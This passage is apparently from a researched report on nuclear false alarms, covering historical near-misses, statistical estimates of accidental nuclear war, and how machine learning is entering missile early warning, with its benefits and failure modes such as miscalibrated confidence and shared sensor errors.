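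The promise may not achieve much. The three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

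## How close did past false alarms come to causing a war?

No false alarm has started a nuclear war, but researchers who have studied the same incidents disagree about how close any of them came. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, one of which, the Second World War, did. It does not calculate a probability, because that would require judging how close each incident came. It contrasts a 2014 study that found many incidents came quite close with a 2017 article by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who argued that none had since the Second World War.

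### Why some experts are reassured

Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the alarms of 1979 and 1980, concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. On this reading, the system worked despite the equipment failures, since the officers are part of the system. Later defenders of this view add that no false alarm is known to have brought an American president into a missile attack conference.

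Marsh made a similar case in 1985 against Bernard Bereanu, who had modeled the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as one linked machine, in which a false alarm on one side could set off everything else. Marsh objected that the systems are not linked this way, because the computers that report an attack are separate from those that control launches, and people judge the data at every step. A slow decision can also protect against error. If the screens predict an impact in ten minutes and the officers are still arguing after fifteen, with nothing having hit, there was probably no launch.

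Marsh overstated one point, writing that the sensor sites had detected nothing in any of the six alarms that reached a threat assessment conference. That was true of the alarms caused by the simulated attack and the faulty chip. But the Mount Hebo radar reported a missile in October 1979, and the sensors detected real missiles in March 1980.

All six alarms stopped one level below the conference that the president joins. Defenders of the system can fairly call that a safety margin, but it also means that nobody has seen how an American president responds when officers report an attack with high confidence.

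### Why others credit luck

The worried reading draws on a theory of disasters that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and in a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Extra safeguards can even add to the danger, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

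Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States had hurriedly turned several radars toward Cuba. On 28 October 1962, operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the coincidence was harder to explain than either event would have been alone.

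Radars added hastily in a crisis are a predictable source of false alarms. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which a state that fears a surprise attack switches on extra, less reliable warning systems. This makes a missed attack less likely and a false alarm more likely.

The later American alarms also fit Perrow's theory in part. NORAD checked its lines by sending filler messages, which a faulty chip made look like warnings of an attack, and a conference called partly to reassure everyone led to an aircraft taking off.

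But the theory is hard to refute because it predicts only that accidents will happen "sooner or later," so decades of peace count neither for nor against it. Coupling also varies with launch policy. A false alarm is more tightly linked to war if a state plans to fire within minutes than if it waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan's opponent in a well-known debate, held that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation can make deterrence fail.

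*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study by the British research institute Chatham House that Baum and colleagues contrast with Tertrais, put more weight on individuals. It examined 13 cases and concluded that individual judgement, sometimes against the rules, had repeatedly prevented disaster, and that luck had played a part. The evidence for this is stronger in some cases than in others. Petrov's judgement may have mattered less than people assume, since the computer had already sent the 1983 alarm up the chain of command. Perroots is a better example, because the CIA acknowledged that another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert.

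A third case shows how uncertain the evidence can be. During the Cuban missile crisis, American crews dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasili Arkhipov, another officer aboard, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues note that in other accounts, Arkhipov only helped to calm the commander, and the submarine was never close to firing.

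The safeguards that worked in the United States may also be weaker elsewhere. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack. The National Academies committee gives three reasons the American government did not overreact: other sensors showed no attack, warning officers quickly admitted the mistake, and officials did not expect North Korea to attack Hawaii. The committee then imagines the same mistake in North Korea, which relies on radars and has fewer backups. An officer there might be afraid to admit an error, and recent American threats could have made an attack seem likely.

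### What a run of lucky escapes can prove

The yearly chance of a war caused by a false alarm equals the number of serious false alarms a year multiplied by the probability that every later check fails. The historical record gives a fair idea of the first number but little evidence about the second.

The six American threat assessment conferences of 1977–83 all ended harmlessly, but six cases are too few to show that the risk was low. If each such alarm had a 39% chance of ending in a launch, the chance of six harmless ones in a row would be 0.61⁶, or about 5%. By the usual 5% standard, the record therefore rules out only launch risks above about 39% per alarm.

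The lack of a war limits how high the yearly risk could be in a similar way. If a war has a fixed chance p each year, the probability of n peaceful years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied this to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and could rule out only yearly risks above 8%, with 95% confidence. Extending the period to 2026 lowers the limit to about 6%.

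The absence of war is also weak evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. Fifty-one years without war would be 95% likely if the yearly risk were 0.1% and 60% likely if it were 1%, so the record favors the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1.

Near-misses are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how close they came to war. They prove that a particular error can happen and often show which check stopped it. Baum and colleagues describe a state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross before the state fires. In a close call, the inclination nearly reaches the threshold. Nobody can measure either, and both change with the people in charge. Even a rough guess at closeness is difficult for the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because they ended before a president had to decide anything.

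### The 50% estimate

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that during a long crisis there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

Wallace and colleagues estimated how much time a state would have to decide after detecting and assessing an attack and leaving time for its own launch. By their best guesses, which Barrett and colleagues reproduce, an American president facing submarine-launched missiles would have no time if two kinds of sensor had to agree, and 3.25 minutes if one were enough. For land-based missiles, the figures are 15.25 and 20.25 minutes. Wallace and colleagues concluded that both superpowers would probably feel forced to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, because otherwise they would have almost no time to decide.

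They then used NORAD's figures on false alarms. Most alarms are over within minutes. A dangerous one lasts longer than the time available, so the leader must choose before officers have found the error. If w is the decision time and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, and if resolution times follow the common exponential pattern, the probability that an alarm outlasts the decision time is:

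P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

The result depends heavily on how much time officers have to resolve an alarm. At NORAD's 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would produce about 21 alarms. Suppose that officers need 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one. If every alarm seemed to show submarine missiles, about 40% would last longer than the 3.25 minutes available, and at least one such alarm would be almost certain. If every alarm seemed to show land-based missiles, only about 0.3% would last too long, and the chance of at least one would be about 6%. That chance would reach 50% if about one alarm in 30 lasted longer than the decision time.

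The 50% is the chance of a severe alarm during a crisis that has already begun. It is often misread as the chance of war, which also requires a leader to believe the alarm and fire.

Marsh had criticized Sennott and Crissey's 1984 forerunner of this model for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although officers settled nearly all of them by ordinary procedure and some concerned real test launches. Marsh also objected to the assumption that a state would retaliate automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Both objections have merit, but the first applies less to the 1986 conclusion about crises, because an unresolved alarm may matter more under crisis rules than in peacetime.

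In Marsh's estimates, the risk of accidental war depends heavily on the launch rule. False alarms from two independent kinds of sensor would coincide only about once in 19,500 years, but if a warning from one sensor were enough to prompt a launch, the expected time until an accidental war could be as short as one year. Marsh called the one-year figure a lower bound because it assumes that a president acts on the first warning that one sensor seems to support.

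### A fault tree for war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues added an estimate of how often crises occur, which Wallace and colleagues had not made. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to find out how complicated systems, such as nuclear power plants, could fail.

The failure in this fault tree is an American or Russian launch in response to a false warning. In calm times, that requires an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a decision to raise it to an attack conference, and a leader who decides to fire. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm can start the same sequence if officers fail to resolve it in time. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this adds little. In the version where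 leaders might fire even in calm times, ordinary false alarms lead to an attack conference about once a century, and terrorism leads to one about once in 1,700 years.

Alarms arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Many of the inputs are guesses, so Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and had a computer run the model 10,000 times with different values. The main inputs were:

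| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Lower-level alarms a year | One of NORAD's seven yearly counts, from 43 to 255 |
| Threat assessment conferences a year | Zero or two, as in NORAD's data |
| Average time to resolve a lower-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Chance that a leader fires after an attack conference, calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% |
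| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% |

The 2% for a crisis treats the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years, and the 6% assumes three. These were the results:

| Yearly chance of war by mistake | Leaders might fire even in calm times | Leaders would fire only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

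The often-quoted 0.9% is therefore the median of the more pessimistic version, which assumes that an American or Russian leader might act on a false warning in a quiet year. Without that assumption, the median falls to 0.3%. Over 50 years, a constant annual risk of 0.9% adds up to a 36% chance of war, and 0.3% adds up to 14%. The ranges are so wide that neither median deserves much weight alone.

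### Where the numbers come from

Some of the most important inputs describe things that have never happened, such as a leader firing on a false alarm. For these, Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times the event could have happened and didn't. After n such occasions, the average estimate is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

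They counted one occasion in calm times when a leader had to decide whether to launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives a one in three chance of launch. They counted none during a crisis, which gives one in two. These estimates are high because there are so few cases to count, and they are not evidence that leaders are that ready to fire.

Oddly, the method can also raise the estimated danger when a near-miss turns out to have been less serious than believed. Podvig doubts that anyone activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase in 1995. If he is right and the incident no longer counts, n falls to zero, and the average chance that a leader fires in calm times rises from 33% to 50%.

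The formula has a similar effect on the number of alarms. Suppose each country holds threat assessment conferences at NORAD's average rate, for a combined total of about 1.7 a year, or about 63 over 37 years. None led to an attack conference by the paper's method of counting, so the average chance that the next one will is 1 in 65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 gives about a 2.6% chance of an attack conference each year, and a one-in-three chance of firing reduces this to about 0.9%. Calm times raise the mean in the results by a similar amount, one percentage point.

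Halving the number of alarms would barely change the estimated chance of an attack conference, because the estimated chance of each alarm escalating would rise and offset the lower rate. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this effect. Their estimate for calm times therefore mostly reflects the fact that 37 years passed without an attack conference. The same calculation for 51 years without one would give a figure about a quarter lower, even if no radar, computer or procedure had changed.

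Barrett and colleagues appear to count the 1995 rocket inconsistently. They treat it as roughly equivalent to an attack conference when estimating what leaders would do, but seem to leave it out when estimating how often alarms get that far. Including it in the second estimate would roughly double the calculated chance that a serious alarm reaches that stage.

### Old data and borrowed procedures

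The alarm figures are American and date from 1977–83. NORAD has since replaced sensors and computers, and nobody outside the government knows whether false alarms have become more or less common. Barrett and colleagues also say that a threat assessment conference follows when a second sensor system supports the first, but several of the conferences they count do not fit that description. The Mount Hebo alarm came from a single radar, and in November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors contradicted the display. Counting these conferences as confirmed alarms probably makes the estimate for calm times too high.

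They also assume that Russia's warning system and procedures work roughly like America's. The model gives each country an equal chance of receiving the false alarm. If Russia waits for nuclear explosions before it fires, as Podvig argues the Soviet Union did in 1983, a false alarm there could not cause a launch in calm times, so the estimate would fall by up to half. If Russian leaders plan to fire on warning, they are worse off than the Americans, because for submarine missiles the model gives them at most one minute to decide, and most likely none.

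Real alarms were not independent either. The faulty chip caused three in ten days, and test data leaked repeatedly. Alarms are probably also more frequent in a crisis, because states switch on extra sensors and move their forces. Clustering in quiet periods may do little harm, since officers grow suspicious of alarms from a known fault, but clustering in a crisis would make the model's estimate too low.

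In 2013 Barrett and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, because most of their evidence came from the Cold War. They added that U.S.-Russian relations could get worse, and since then Russia has invaded Ukraine and New START has expired. Their result depends heavily on how often crises occur. If leaders would fire only in a crisis, the risk of war by mistake is roughly proportional to that frequency.

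The authors do not claim to know whether their risk estimate is too high or too low overall. Some of their ranges probably inflate it, while failures that nobody has thought of would add to the risk. They advise readers to rely more on ranges and general trends than on particular numbers.

### Are such estimates useful?

Hellman, a cryptographer who has long written about nuclear risk, put the yearly chance that deterrence fails at about 1%, which seems to agree with the 0.9%. According to the National Academies study, he starts with a risk that is plainly too high, 1% a day, and one that seems plainly too low, one in a million a year. He then moves both limits inward by a factor of ten at a time until he can no longer easily rule out what remains. The committee thought the approach deserved more study but noted that it had not been widely tested.

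The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks. Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, while Barrett and colleagues estimate only war by mistake. If both were right, false alarms would account for nearly all the risk, which few people believe. The estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rates from Hellman. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, most assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

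The National Academies committee concluded that there is too little direct evidence to estimate the probability of nuclear war empirically. It found that past near-misses and false alerts may supply some statistics, but experts have to fill the gaps with judgement. It warned that a single figure for the overall risk ["may have little or no policy relevance"](National Academies).

The committee saw more value in narrower questions, such as whether a communications link works as intended, and in setting out how a failure could happen. It cites the fault tree of Barrett and colleagues as an aid to qualitative analysis. Used that way, the tree shows which inputs matter most: the time available to decide, the yearly number of threat assessment conferences, the share of alarms that point to submarines instead of land-based missiles, and the chance that a leader fires. Governments have records bearing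 on the first three inputs but not the fourth, and they could publish more of these records, as NORAD did until the mid-1980s.

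## Where is AI entering early warning, and what is it meant to improve?

Warning satellites have become more sensitive since NORAD stopped publishing its counts of alarms. They now detect more things that are not missiles, and American officials cite the resulting volume of data as their main reason for wanting AI in early warning. Public evidence that AI has entered early warning is still limited, and consists mainly of one American software contract, an American call for proposals, some Chinese research papers and much discussion.

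The American systems in service automatically detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. In September 2025 the military accepted new software for processing missile-warning data. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone* credits the software with greater accuracy, a faster pace and more automation. Software that follows fixed rules can provide all of these improvements, so this description isn't evidence that the new software uses machine learning.

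Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command systems from hackers, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. AI may therefore reach warning officers through intelligence reports before it reaches the computers that process sensor data. This matters because, according to Blair, NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as a satellite or a radar during the Cold War.

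### Software to filter false missile tracks

The best-documented American project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the defense contractor Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force. A track is the path a computer plots through successive detections of a moving object or hot spot. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the Space Force tracks more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Sodders calls these "false alarms," but very few can have become warnings of attack, since NORAD held only 255 conferences on possible threats even in 1983, the busiest year on record.

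Together, the two figures imply only five or six real events a month. That is also hard to reconcile with Hayes, who analyzed Strategic Command's 2011 instruction and cites six to 20 missiles on a single quiet shift. The numbers probably cover different things, so the ratio is best treated as a rough sign of how much operators have to discard.

The idea came from Anita McCorvey, who ran support for the Space Force's warning satellites, and her team. In 2022 it won an internal competition and $3 million toward its $5.4 million budget. The U.S. Space Force likened such software to a spam filter in its announcement of the winners, *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. Engineers train the program on past tracks already labeled real or false. It then uses dozens of features, such as speed, altitude and motion, to sort each new track as real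 or false as the data arrive.

In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the method removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. An undated Northrop Grumman company page, *Ground Systems*, gives the reduction as 70%. If there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, an 80% cut would leave 240 and a 70% cut would leave 360. Operators would have far fewer tracks to check, but any remaining track would still almost certainly be false.

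The claim about real events is harder to judge because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the usual ratio held, there were only about 83. A filter that discarded 3% of real launches would still have an 8% chance of passing all 83, so a perfect score would be weak evidence. The engineers may well have included more real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track the software doubts. McCorvey's team proposed to reduce how many false events operators see. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, in January 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Stengel's version is safer but saves less work, because operators still have to review every track. He added that engineers would have to retrain the software whenever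 another country changed its missiles or built new ones.

The Space Force expected to accept the software for operational use by March 2025. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would go into the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System, the main American warning satellites, that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that this happened. In November 2026, Agahi still wrote that the software could help "if successful." It may be delayed, abandoned, or in use without a public announcement.

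### The 2026 call for fused warning

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to propose software for its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Proposals were due by 24 September.

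This is sensor fusion, combining data from several sensors into one computed judgement, with intelligence added. Fusion appeals to militaries because weak signals can support each other. A faint heat reading and a faint radar echo might each fall below its own threshold, yet a missile may be the most likely explanation for both. Fusion can also keep working when one sensor fails. But a single result can make it unclear which sensor detected what.

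The unit set a limit of five seconds, and preferably two, for data to appear on a screen after it arrives. It wants the software to attach a confidence score to each alert, explain its reasoning and record where the data came from. An officer who has time to read that record could use it to trace a fused result to a particular satellite or radar.

The alerts must also suit three kinds of workflow. With an analyst "in the loop," a person has to approve each step. With a human "on the loop," the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. The third kind is fully automated, and the unit wants direct links between machines to drive automated command-and-control systems. A confidence score plays a different role in each workflow. An analyst can treat it as one piece of evidence among several, but in an automated workflow it might determine whether the system acts.

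The call concerns "space and missile threats" and does not mention nuclear warning. Military Times connected it to missile defense, where operators must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors such as the Patriot. It also noted similar projects, including a partnership between Northrop and the AI firm Camgian. But the same satellites warn of both short-range missiles and nuclear attack, so a tool built for one job could easily be used for the other. A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without further competition. For now, the call is only a request, and bidders are to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, which is very different from a nuclear command post.

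The unit hopes the software will predict threats as well as detect them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a polemical article from June 2026, warns that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to foresee a launch and disrupt it before it happens. The KGB's RYaN program had already tried to infer a coming attack from scattered signs.

### What American commanders promise

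Strategic Command (STRATCOM) said in 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" and that "AI will not replace leadership." According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, its commander, General Anthony Cotton, wanted AI to process the vast amounts of data related to nuclear weapons but insisted that people would decide what to do with the weapons.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Cotton's fuller statement to the Senate in March 2025. Cotton promised that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." He also said that the command needed data scientists to make full use of AI, and that new digital engineering tools offered a chance to "bridge the gap" toward adopting it in nuclear systems, which suggests that a gap remained. Hays adds that the military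 is only now replacing many of these systems' analog components with digital ones, which any machine-learning program would need.

Space Force officers sound more eager, though they too leave the timing open. General David Miller, head of the service's operations command, said it would have to use all the machine learning it could and adopt AI tools "when they are ready," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*. Neuman, an Air Force general, cautioned in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it."

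The United States formally promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise does not ban AI from nuclear command systems, though people often read it that way. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who suggested such a promise in 2021, calls that reading "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout those systems, especially in early warning and detection, and would exclude it only from the decision to launch.

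The word "informing" could still cover early warning, since an officer's judgement of an alarm informs the president. But the sentence leaves unclear whether a person must look at the tracks that a filter has discarded. Congress was no more specific in the defense act for 2025, where it declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and listed the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions."

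### Chinese research on fused detection

China's military researchers have published more openly about AI in missile warning than its commanders have. The Jamestown Foundation found several studies by authors linked to the People's Liberation Army, China's military, that used machine learning or similar models to combine different sensors' measurements of a missile and classify it. Authors from units at a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a data-fusion system to make detection faster and more automatic.

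Other Chinese papers deal directly with false alarms. Researchers connected with the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied which heat sources in space mislead infrared satellites and reviewed ways to suppress the resulting errors. Another group proposed combining several successive scans before declaring a detection, so that a momentary flicker would not be counted as one. These are ordinary engineering methods, and not all of them need AI.

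Some Chinese analysts have larger hopes, expecting AI to improve warning data, separate real alarms from false ones, and give leaders more time to decide. Jamestown's analysts read this as a preference for technical solutions over procedures that would slow a response, which fits China's move toward launching before the first incoming warheads detonate. They also cite a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missed attacks. But in 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper pointed to the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

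Jamestown's analysts cannot say with high confidence whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree before it would launch. They would see signs of such a rule if Chinese engineers built a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor, if fused results served only as advice, or if leaders talked more about false alarms. Few of these signs appear in Chinese journals, but journals are weak evidence about a secret system because they cover what engineers are trying, not what commanders have installed.

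### Russia and the other nuclear states

Discussion of AI in Russia's nuclear forces usually turns to Perimeter, the Soviet system known in the West as the Dead Hand. Perimeter was meant to get launch orders through if an attack had destroyed the leadership. It was built for retaliation rather than missile detection, and it dates from an era when automated systems followed fixed rules. It is therefore not evidence of whether Russia uses machine learning to interpret data from its satellites and radars.

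American officials have offered more suspicion than evidence about whether China and Russia let AI authorize nuclear operations. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in August 2024 General Cotton told reporters the two countries might not share the American ban on doing so. In the same briefing he suggested that the United States might need more nuclear weapons, which gave him a reason to stress the danger from both rivals. Three months later, China and the United States publicly stated that people must control the use of nuclear weapons.

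Britain and France had made their own versions of the American promise in 2022. All these statements concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, and none describes the software a country runs in its warning centers. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how each military is adopting AI is "obviously a well-kept secret." The statements give no information about India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

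### What AI could improve

The best technical argument for AI is that it can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which normally trade off against each other. A system that measures only brightness will mistake some sunlit clouds for missiles. A classifier can also weigh speed, altitude, shape and how the track develops, and a cloud does not accelerate upward for several minutes as a rocket does. Operators can then concentrate on the tracks the classifier has not ruled out.

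It is less clear how much this would reduce the most serious alarms. A filter for satellite tracks would not have prevented any of the four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. Their causes were a radar misreading of a falling rocket body, a simulation that appeared on live screens, real Soviet missile launches, and a chip that corrupted messages. A filter might have helped with the Soviet alarm of 1983, when a satellite's computer apparently classified reflected sunlight as launches. But its training data would have needed to include similar reflections, which were rare.

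Agahi also suggests using AI to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Existing systems already do this in some form, so AI would only make the comparison finer, and it would work best on familiar missiles. Even a perfect match would identify only the missile. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 involved real missiles, and the question was where they were going and why. Agahi similarly cautions that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that AI may lack.

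A third use is to monitor the warning system itself. Software can learn what normal readings look like and report unusual patterns that suggest a broken sensor or unreliable data. This could matter most in a crisis, because NORAD's Cold War rules treated an unexplained sensor failure then as a sign of attack. If software could show that a satellite had failed for an ordinary reason, officers would have one less false indication. But software may be unable to tell a malfunction from sabotage, and simpler checks can catch some faults without machine learning. After June 1980, engineers added a check value to NORAD's messages that would reveal a changed digit.

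The most important benefit for leaders is time. In the Chatham House article *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that faster analysis in early warning could give leaders more time to deliberate and de-escalate. Vaddi likewise thinks that a president with a few more minutes and better information might make a more prudent decision, perhaps even choosing to ride out an attack.

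The exponential formula in Wallace and colleagues' estimate can be used to calculate how much faster alarm resolution could help. With 3.25 minutes to decide on a submarine attack and an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, about 40% of alarms would still be unresolved when time ran out. If AI halved the average to 1.75 minutes, the share would fall to e^(−3.25/1.75), or about 16%. That would be a large improvement from saving an average of 1.75 minutes per alarm, provided the faster answers were as reliable as the slower ones.

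Software cannot shorten some delays. A ground radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Officers also need minutes to reach the president and explain what they know, so a result in two seconds instead of five would barely change Blair's timeline. AI would save the most time where people now compare displays and look for the source of an error.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who fear AI in nuclear command also see stabilizing uses for it, including better early warning and more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces. Messmer's reservation is that engineers have plenty of training data on missile tests and false tracks but little on nuclear crises, which are rare and differ from one another, and in which leaders would most need the extra minutes.

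## How could AI cause or hide a false alarm?

Engineers who build missile-warning software can learn from thousands of real launches but not from a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened. Software trained on tests and simulations could cause a false alarm by misjudging something unfamiliar. It could also hide a false alarm by removing evidence that officers could have used to recognize it. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists unreliable output, cyberattacks and a lack of good data among the problems that may slow the adoption of AI in nuclear forces.

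### Learning without examples of an attack

The lack of examples is a bigger problem for recognizing an attack than for spotting a launch. Missiles fired in tests and conventional wars give off the same kind of heat as nuclear-armed ones, so a classifier can learn from them to tell a missile plume from a cloud. But there is no record of hundreds of missiles rising together, or of a warning network under attack, so engineers have to simulate these events.

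Detection programs trained on simulated data can perform poorly on real data. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 artificial thermal scenes containing nearly 30,000 drones, trained detection programs on them and tested the programs on 3,000 real images. Programs trained only on artificial scenes did not carry over well to real ones, but adding 100 real images to the training data improved them substantially. The artificial scenes looked plausible but did not accurately reproduce how heat spreads or how a thermal camera responds to it. Military simulations of missile plumes are probably more faithful, since governments have measured real plumes for decades. But early-warning sensors have never recorded a nuclear attack, so there are no real images of one to add to the training data.

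According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), military AI can do extremely well on data similar to its training set but perform poorly in a new environment. In missile warning, it could mistake an unusual reflection for a missile, or dismiss a real missile as a reflection because it looks unusual.

One remedy is a second program that flags any input unlike the training data, so that officers know when to distrust the first. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared several such tools. Those that examined images in batches worked well once enough images had accumulated. Those that examined each image separately worked in real time but may be less accurate. An officer with a few minutes to decide would need the real-time kind. Even a better tool could flag both an attack and a freak reflection,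 because a real attack would also be unfamiliar.

More testing before the software enters service would help, but it is limited by the same shortage of data. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) points out that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect, and so cannot try every uncommon scenario.

### When a high confidence score is wrong

Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each judgement. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 94% of the events scored at 94% turn out to be real.

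A classifier's confidence score can be well calibrated in the laboratory but badly wrong in service, because the mix of real and false events is different. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false missile tracks, and it gives a new track a score of 94%. In the laboratory, the odds that the track is real would be about 16 to 1. But the Space Force has reported about 1,200 false tracks for every real one. With that mix, the odds fall to 16 to 1,200, or about a 1.3% chance that the track is real. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true mix, but while they know it roughly for launches, nobody knows it for attacks.

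An unfamiliar object causes a different error. A classifier trained to recognize only missiles, clouds and aircraft normally divides its confidence among those three categories, so it can give a high "missile" score to an object that is none of them.

In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz imagine a deep-learning model that gives a senior official a 94% probability of a launch, with no way to reconstruct how it reached that figure. Petrov could doubt the satellites in 1983 because he knew they were new and understood how they might fail. The official would have no such grounds for doubt, and might also mistake a probable launch for a probable attack.

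Language models can overestimate how likely events are, which is the calibration error that matters most for false alarms. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate probabilities for 568 forecasting questions that had already been settled. All three overestimated the probabilities, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Events they rated about 50% likely usually happened less than half the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an analyst who asked such a model whether a rival was preparing to attack would have received an answer biased toward yes.

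Engineers can recalibrate a score by comparing past scores with what happened. This works for launches but not for attacks, because there are no past attacks to compare the scores with. Nazir and Imtiaz favor "default-to-delay," under which a warning system slows down when it receives anomalous data. If a land-based missile were half an hour away, the delay could give officers time to look for an error, but a submarine-launched missile leaves very little time to spare. The rule also depends on the software recognizing its input as anomalous, which a classifier that is confident but wrong would fail to do.

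### Fused sensors and shared errors

Dual phenomenology works because two kinds of sensor rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose two independent channels each err on 1 occasion in 1,000. They then err together on 1 in a million. If 1% of each channel's errors have a cause that misleads both, the joint rate is:

(0.01 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011

That is about 11 in a million, eleven times what it would be if the errors were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared errors.

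| Share of each channel's errors with a common cause | Occasions per million when both channels err |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

Better sensors reduce joint errors much less when the channels share some errors. If each channel erred only once in 10,000 occasions and the errors were independent, both would err together once in 100 million occasions, a hundredfold improvement. If 1% of errors were shared, the joint rate would be about 1 in a million, only eleven times better than before.

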